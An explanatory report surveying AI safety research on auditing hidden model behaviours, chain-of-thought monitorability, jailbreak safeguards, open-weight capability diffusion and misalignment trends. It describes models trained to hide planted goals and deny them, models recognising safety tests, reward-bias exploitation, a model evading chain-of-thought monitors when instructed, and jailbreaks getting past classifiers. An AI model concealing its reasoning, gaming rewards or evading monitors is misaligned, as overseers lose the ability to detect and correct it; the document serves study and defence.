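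Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger version with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

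| Help given to the investigator, besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second AI that supplies openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that supplies plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did not help on harder models and sometimes made results worse. Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs, although every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator had ten guesses.

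The investigator is partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often underused a tool, or saw the right evidence but failed to draw a conclusion from it. A stronger investigator might do much better with the same tools. If so, audits could improve along with general capability, as people who expect opacity to be temporary would predict.

A later experiment succeeded more cleanly. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method looks for features that a model has and a set of reference models lacks. It found features whose most typical texts named the dessert, and suppressing the features it found for each objective cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. But the search compared prompts that brought out the objective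 with prompts that did not, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would not have those prompts.

### Words a model is ready to write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use their tool, the Jacobian lens, to translate the activations in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to write, whether or not it writes them.

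They nudge the activations in a middle layer, in effect, and calculate how the nudge would change the activations in the final layer, at that word and at later ones. The average of this effect over 1,000 prompts is a table of numbers, J. The model already has a last step, W, that turns final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens is:

word scores = W × J × h

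The highest-scoring words describe the activations h. The averaging separates what the model is generally ready to put into words from what it is doing with one particular prompt.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and then "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, it showed words for manipulation and panic that did not appear in the output. It also sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those representations, some models behaved maliciously where they had previously behaved well. The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited biases in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

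The words also seem to reflect representations that the model uses. When these are suppressed, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning.

This is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who want to check a model's intentions, because researchers don't have to choose the concept in advance. But the basic lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and it can't read most of what the model represents. Tests on two models with known faults also can't show how often the lens would miss an intention that nobody had planted.

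### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. Anyone can read it without special tools, and a second AI can check it for signs of trouble. Such monitoring works only if the text reflects what determines the model's behaviour. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful*.

A common test of a model's stated reasoning uses misleading hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice chemistry question with a remark that a professor favours answer B, which is wrong. If the model chooses B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. A model that followed the hint but wrote only about chemistry has left out the reason for its answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes followed hints without mentioning them.

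Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. In more than half, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, which matters because many users see only the answer. This happened in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, but only 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

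The percentages depend a good deal on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to decide whether a model had acknowledged a hint. One put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and the other at 82.6%. For hints that appeal to the user's or an expert's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Small differences in faithfulness between studies therefore mean little unless they used the same scoring method.

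The hint test checks for one missing reason. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compares the written steps with the steps that interpretability tools find inside the model. Agreement in three small models ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 would be perfect. On two-step questions like the one about Dallas, the written reasoning named the intermediate step in 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, but the tools found no sign that the model had recalled it internally. In those cases, the model seems to have reached the answer by a shortcut and written down a step it had not used. The tools also make mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

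Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can answer an easy question using its activations alone, so the text it writes may contribute little to the answer. On a long and difficult task, it probably has to write down intermediate results to finish.

### GPT-6 Astra

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* recounts that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. There was still some reassuring evidence in spring 2026, when OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which made it less likely that they could keep revealing material out of them.

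GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

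OpenAI tested Astra with and without instructions to evade the monitors. When instructed to evade, the model could sometimes escape detection, and OpenAI notes that its concern about evasion rests largely on these tests. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of this drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. A few days after the release, OpenAI updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the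 limits of monitoring.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a "looped" design that runs the same layers several times before producing a word, which lets a model do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

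If the design caused the decline, companies could choose a different one, with some loss of efficiency. If the model's greater control over its own reasoning caused it, the problem may grow with capability. Astra differs from Sol in both respects, so comparing the two can't separate the effects.

Training may be able to reverse such a decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that shares more information with the output. They used mutual information, which measures the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, the uncertainty is two bits. Reasoning that always shows which answer will follow shares two bits with the output, while reasoning that always narrows the choice to two equally likely answers shares one.

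In three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, the method recovered most or all of the loss. It also improved models with no such loss and made their unsafe behaviour easier to predict. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem, but the method doesn't guarantee truthful reasoning. A loan model that always writes "short credit history" before a refusal would score well even if the applicant's postcode had decided the outcome. Success with three test models also doesn't establish that the method would work on a model like Astra, or that companies would accept any loss of performance it caused.

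### Amodei's race and Nanda's reply

Amodei's 2025 essay describes a race between interpretability and model capability. He wants a test like a medical brain scan that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to jailbreaks. He bets strongly that interpretability will make this possible in 5 to 10 years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. But he thinks AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems in total ignorance of how they work.

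Anthropic therefore set a more ambitious goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also wants more researchers in the field, laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He argues that the controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of that time to work on interpretability.

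The goal is now between three and fifteen months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Published results are well short of it. In *AuditBench*, tools that read activations were less useful than tools that work with text, and neither kind was reliable. But *AuditBench* predates the Jacobian lens, and a company's private tools may be better than the ones it publishes.

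Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind results on sparse autoencoders, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He has since changed his mind and written a reply to Amodei's essay. Like Hubinger, he thinks a deceptive model's internal computation may be harder to fake than its behaviour. But he argues that interpretability has serious problems even when models aren't deceptive. The tools make errors and miss features, and researchers have no known correct account of a model to check their findings against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside their tidier mechanisms.

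His most important objection is that it is very hard to prove something is absent. Researchers who found a mechanism for deception would have strong evidence, but they would learn little from a failed search, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether they would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it before they could rule deception out.

Nanda and Amodei are closer than they may appear. Nanda doubts that very high reliability is achievable for systems far more capable than people, while Amodei writes that each advance in interpretability helps even if the race is never completely won. Nanda also allows that large numbers of AI researchers could produce breakthroughs he can't foresee. He recommends combining several imperfect checks with different weaknesses, starting with probes that use little compute and trigger tests that use more.

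A hypothetical example shows why a single check is not enough. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe flags 99% of the deceptive outputs and 1% of the honest ones. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If a second check with the same error rates examines only the flagged outputs, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for a person to read. But if both checks make mistakes on the same outputs, the second removes almost none of the false alarms.

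### What opacity is shrinking relative to

Researchers can see far more inside a given model than they could when DARPA's programme ended. They can find a concept in the activations, follow it through several steps and predict what will happen when they change it. In this sense models are becoming less opaque, and some of the progress is so recent that earlier pessimism about particular tools may already be out of date.

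It is much less clear that researchers are catching up with the newest models. Most of the detailed work is on small or older models, and researchers rarely run the same test of opacity on a leading model and its successor. OpenAI ran such a test on written reasoning and found the newer model harder to monitor. One pair of models from one company doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that general progress can make a model more opaque.

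The gap is widest when explanations are judged by what people want them for. An applicant who was refused a loan can't learn why from a graph of features that takes a specialist hours to read. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous hidden aim can learn that an audit found none, but not yet how reliable that finding is.

Opacity therefore looks like a risk that dedicated work can reduce but that better AI does not reduce by itself. The work also has to continue, because new model designs can make existing tools less useful. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt such designs if they are more efficient, so how opaque future models are depends partly on whether developers make readable reasoning a design requirement.

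## Experiments on safeguards against misuse

A chatbot trained to do what its user asks usually cannot tell why the user is asking. A parent and a poisoner may both want to know which household products are dangerous to mix, and the correct answer helps both. Developers therefore add *safeguards*, meaning any measures meant to prevent harmful answers to harmful requests.

Refusal training is one safeguard. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or let it respond to such requests and score refusals higher, until it declines similar requests. This changes what the model tends to say but removes little of what it learned in pre-training, so a jailbreak can still bring that knowledge out.

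Filters are separate programs that monitor the conversation. An input filter reads the request, and an output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A filter can mistakenly allow a poisoner's request or block a chemistry student's. Because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless, the rate of successful attacks means little without the rate of false refusals. The cost of running a filter also matters, since it has to read every conversation.

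### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company built the first ones:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
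2. A language model wrote many requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Programs translated and reworded this material, and disguised some of it as jailbreaks.
4. An algorithm trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second classifier keeps estimating, as the answer appears, whether the whole of it will be harmful.

The classifiers are meant mainly to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that one answer is of little use to a novice, who needs many detailed answers to make a weapon and cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

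Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A more practical version, which was not the system attacked in those 3,000 hours, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automatic tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real requests and needed 23.7% more computing.

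*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the request because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. To save computing, the system works in two stages. The first uses a linear probe to check every conversation. This is the simple tool that beat sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and it adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. On one mid-sized open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

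If the probe's score is high, the second stage begins. A separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on stored jailbreaks, combining a probe with a classifier worked much better than either alone. Their outputs also agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, so each was more likely to catch jailbreaks the other missed.

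During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of them to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests. Some of the flagged requests were probably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals was probably lower.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each version. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

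| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

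The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by more than 96%. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of real requests when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier system for their own tests to 0.05% with the new one. The headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% overstates this improvement.

The gain in security is less certain, because it is based on finding only one flaw. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The three newer designs together provide better evidence, with 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate.

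Attackers found four jailbreaks that got past the earlier classifiers and got all eight questions answered, after 27 hours of work on average. They found none for the final system in about 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Such experts might also be able to jailbreak the final version.

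A successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but Cunningham and colleagues are concerned by the gap between the two results, because attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Expert time to a jailbreak

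The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

But some of these jailbreaks took far more work than others. On one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On another, released six months later, experts had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need much longer.

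Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher late that year, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. How much the forty-fold improvement matters therefore depends on what a criminal wants and which model he uses.

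The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure of protection, because an expert who finds one can publish or sell it for others to use. A company that runs its own model can fix the weakness, so the model's security depends partly on how soon the company notices.

AISI found that more capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Its researchers compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The correlation was weak, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the program monitoring it is too weak to interpret the conversation. AISI concludes that security depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is good evidence that dedicated work reduces misuse, and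 it counts against the idea that general progress alone will do so.

A filter for dangerous chemistry does little to stop prompt injection. A hidden instruction to forward an inbox contains nothing harmful, and would be a legitimate request if it came from the inbox's owner. The defence has to establish who gave the instruction, which is harder than recognising a forbidden topic. Even so, such attacks succeeded less often in 2025 than before.

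### Attack and defence as both spend more

Companies usually test how well a given model resists attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, instead varied the size of the model and the amount of computing used for defence and for attack. They used two families of open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. They took examples a model had got right, used an automated attack to alter them, and measured how often the model then got them wrong.

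Without defensive training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures safeguards by how much computing an attacker needs to defeat them, also found that size alone does not consistently help. It adds that some later stages of training can make models easier to attack, perhaps because those stages reward correct answers without rewarding careful refusals.

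Defensive training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more compute. They were also better at resisting attacks somewhat different from those in training, but no model reliably resisted very different ones.

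To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains more. The relation is roughly

A = k × Dˢ

where A is the attacker's computing, D is the defender's, and k and s are constants for a given model. If s is 1, both sides have to double their spending together. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep up while spending less and less in proportion. For example, suppose s is 0.5. When the defender spends 100 times as much, the attacker needs only 10 times as much to get the same result.

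For every model studied, s was below 1, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their spending. But k was higher for larger models, which means attacks on them cost more to begin with. If that trend continues, sufficiently large models with defensive training could eventually cost less to defend than to attack.

The result partly supports both sides of the wider dispute. Defence falls behind attack when model size is fixed, but it may catch up as models grow, provided that developers keep paying for the training. That is a long extrapolation, though, because the largest models in the study are far smaller than leading chatbots and the attacks were limited to a few automated kinds. Companies also combine defensive training with filters, which Howe and colleagues did not test. Their work on classifiers is still relevant, because a filter is itself a classifier that attackers try to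 fool.

### How fast a capability spreads

Even if Anthropic's safeguards worked perfectly, a criminal could use another company's model. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Over time, more companies will also be able to build a model with any given capability.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a model of a given quality (the *access effect*), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). Developers with the most computing power therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, but others reach it later as the price falls.

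Suppose the first model with some capability costs $1 billion to train, and the price of matching it falls by two-thirds a year (both figures are invented). After t years the price is:

$1 billion ÷ 3ᵗ

That comes to $111 million after two years, $12 million after four and $1.4 million after six. Good safeguards on the first model can delay misuse during those years, but they don't affect what a later developer does. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare for a capability before attackers can use it easily.

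Open-weight models make the buffer much shorter, because users can download a model instead of paying to train one. They can cheaply remove its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer cannot fix copies they have already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index Epoch used, which combines many tests, the average gap was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

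The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an online essay, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applied to Epoch's figure, four months would become nearly eight. It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

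The cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate these figures. Anthropic released this closed model in February 2026. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that AISI found about as good on narrow cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

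Now suppose that Opus 4.6 can find a certain flaw in some widely used software, and that the software's maker uses it at once and has a repair ready after one month. Customers then install the repair gradually. If L is the lag in months and half of the remaining machines get the repair every h months, the share still exposed when an equally good open-weight model appears is:

(1/2)^((L − 1)/h)

| Time for half of the remaining machines to get the repair | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
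|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |

Three extra months cut the exposure by a factor of eight for organisations that update quickly, but make much less difference for slow ones, which would mainly have to update faster. The example is optimistic for defenders because it assumes that attackers can't jailbreak the closed model in the meantime.

A similar calculation gives a rough date for open-weight models with more worrying cyber skills. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between August and November. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills, based on the newer GLM-5.3, which would point to October or November. An unusually large jump may take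 longer to copy, so even November could be too early.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the same tools can fend off millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The table above supports the critic about slow organisations, but a hospital without access to a closed model would still be better off with an open one.

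### Removing knowledge from the training data

Because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, some researchers have tried to keep such models from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous areas of biology.

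A program first searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the others. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

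The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than guessing on some tests of biology related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models still knew substantially less of it than a model trained on unfiltered data. Earlier methods of making models resist such retraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. Those methods could fail even when the new training had nothing to do with biology, such as when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

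This suggests that developers can build some protection into an open-weight model before they release it. The protection is only partial, because filtered models can still use information they are given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal handling of dangerous topics, reduced this ability. But no defence or combination of defences held up when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

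The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an attacker with a large budget could do. The tests measured harmless knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make one, and leading models are much larger than those tested.

Filtering seems best suited to dangers that depend on rare facts. Cyber skills are harder to remove, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding a flaw to repair. In tests described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI observed that these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A developer who filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably have a poor programming assistant. Filtering also works only for developers who choose to do it, and it doesn't change models that are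 already public.

### A laboratory trial with novices

When safeguards fail, the harm depends on what people can do with the model's answers. Models now outperform experts on many written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety rules and, before the groups separated, the basics of using chatbots. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.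 The AI models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without that protection.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four did in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells growing, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the study tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

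The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to a real attacker, even one using the same models. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and the tasks were separate exercises rather than one long project. These differences could make AI look more or less useful than it would be in a real attack. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, although those who used AI more did not succeed more often. Both groups named YouTube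 as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to handle a pipette better than a description does.

AISI's own studies are less reassuring. The odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for people who had only the internet. In other experiments, novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory work, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI published less detail about these experiments than Hong and colleagues did about theirs, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

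On this evidence, a jailbroken model from mid-2025 gave a beginner good written advice but modest practical help, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based only on written tests. The trial has no earlier or later counterpart, so it doesn't show that the risk is fading. Newer models might give novices more help, and people with laboratory training could already make better use of the advice.

### Cyber skills and the hope of a transition

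Hacking, unlike laboratory biology, requires no physical work by hand, so an AI agent can do it itself and tests come closer to the real activity. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed about half, and one model had completed a task that usually requires a person to have more than ten years of experience.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the doubling time in February 2026 to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although two models are too few to establish a new one. Help Net Security's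 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the 4.7-month estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit on how much text they may process.

At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can complete tasks 36% as long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. An attacker may prefer many cheap attempts to a few good ones.

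The tests overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, but the network had no active defences. A security team might notice the intruder and shut it out, though many small organisations don't have one.

Some people accept that AI will make attacks worse for a while but expect defenders to gain in the end. Old software contains flaws that have gone unnoticed for decades, and AI lets attackers find them. Once software makers use the same tools to check their programs before release, attackers should find fewer flaws. Makers have the source code, they can test it as often as they like without being caught, and one repair protects every customer who installs it.

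A small calculation supports this hope. Suppose programmers add 100 serious flaws to a program each year, and checks at the end of the year remove a fraction q of all the flaws then present. The number left after each check settles at:

100 × (1 − q) ÷ q

If the checks remove half of the flaws, 100 are left. If AI raises that share to 90%, 11 are left. Even if AI also led programmers to write three times as much code with just as many flaws per line, the number would settle at 33.

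The calculation treats the set of possible flaws as fixed, but a more capable model may exploit weaknesses that earlier ones could not recognise, or combine several harmless-looking faults into a serious one. Defenders would then have to recheck a program that one model had cleared when the next appears. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same carefully repaired program and counting the serious new flaws each one finds. If the count falls towards zero, the transition is ending for that program. If each new model finds as many as the last, defenders will have to keep repairing the program for as long as models improve.

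Software fixes also have to be installed. Organisations were slow to replace MD5, and some medical and industrial equipment runs software that its maker no longer updates. Fraud depends less on software, since a convincing message can persuade an employee to send money even if every program works correctly.

The transition is therefore most plausible for software, such as a web browser, that has an active maker and customers who update promptly. For a hospital with old equipment, better flaw-finding may make security worse for years, because attackers can learn from each published repair what is wrong with the machines that never receive it.

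## Experiments on misaligned behaviour in more capable models

AI systems can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. A model may repeat a falsehood, flatter its user or break a rule to finish a task. The most direct way to find out whether such behaviour grows with capability is to run the same test on weaker and stronger models. Researchers have done this for years, and some of the trends they found later reversed.

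### Trends that reversed

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions meant to bring out popular errors found in human writing, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. Larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes.

Other researchers then looked for more tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern they called inverse scaling. On some of these tasks, performance fell as models grew but rose again in the largest ones, so testing only small and medium-sized models would show only the decline. A plausible explanation is that small models guess, medium-sized ones have learned a popular wrong answer, and large ones have also learned that it is wrong.

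The trend in *TruthfulQA* scores also reversed. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* and found that the more capable ones scored clearly higher. The pattern also held, slightly less strongly, for models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so assistant training can't fully explain it. The questions had been public for three years by then, and some models may have learned the answers from discussions of the test. Even so, *TruthfulQA* could no longer serve as an example of a risk that grows with model size.

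### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety tests behave like *TruthfulQA*. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions.
2. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. A standard statistical method combined the 12 results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
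3. They collected the models' results on safety tests, with every scale arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

With n models and no ties, the agreement is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For example, suppose the five most capable models, in order of capability, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite rankings −100%.

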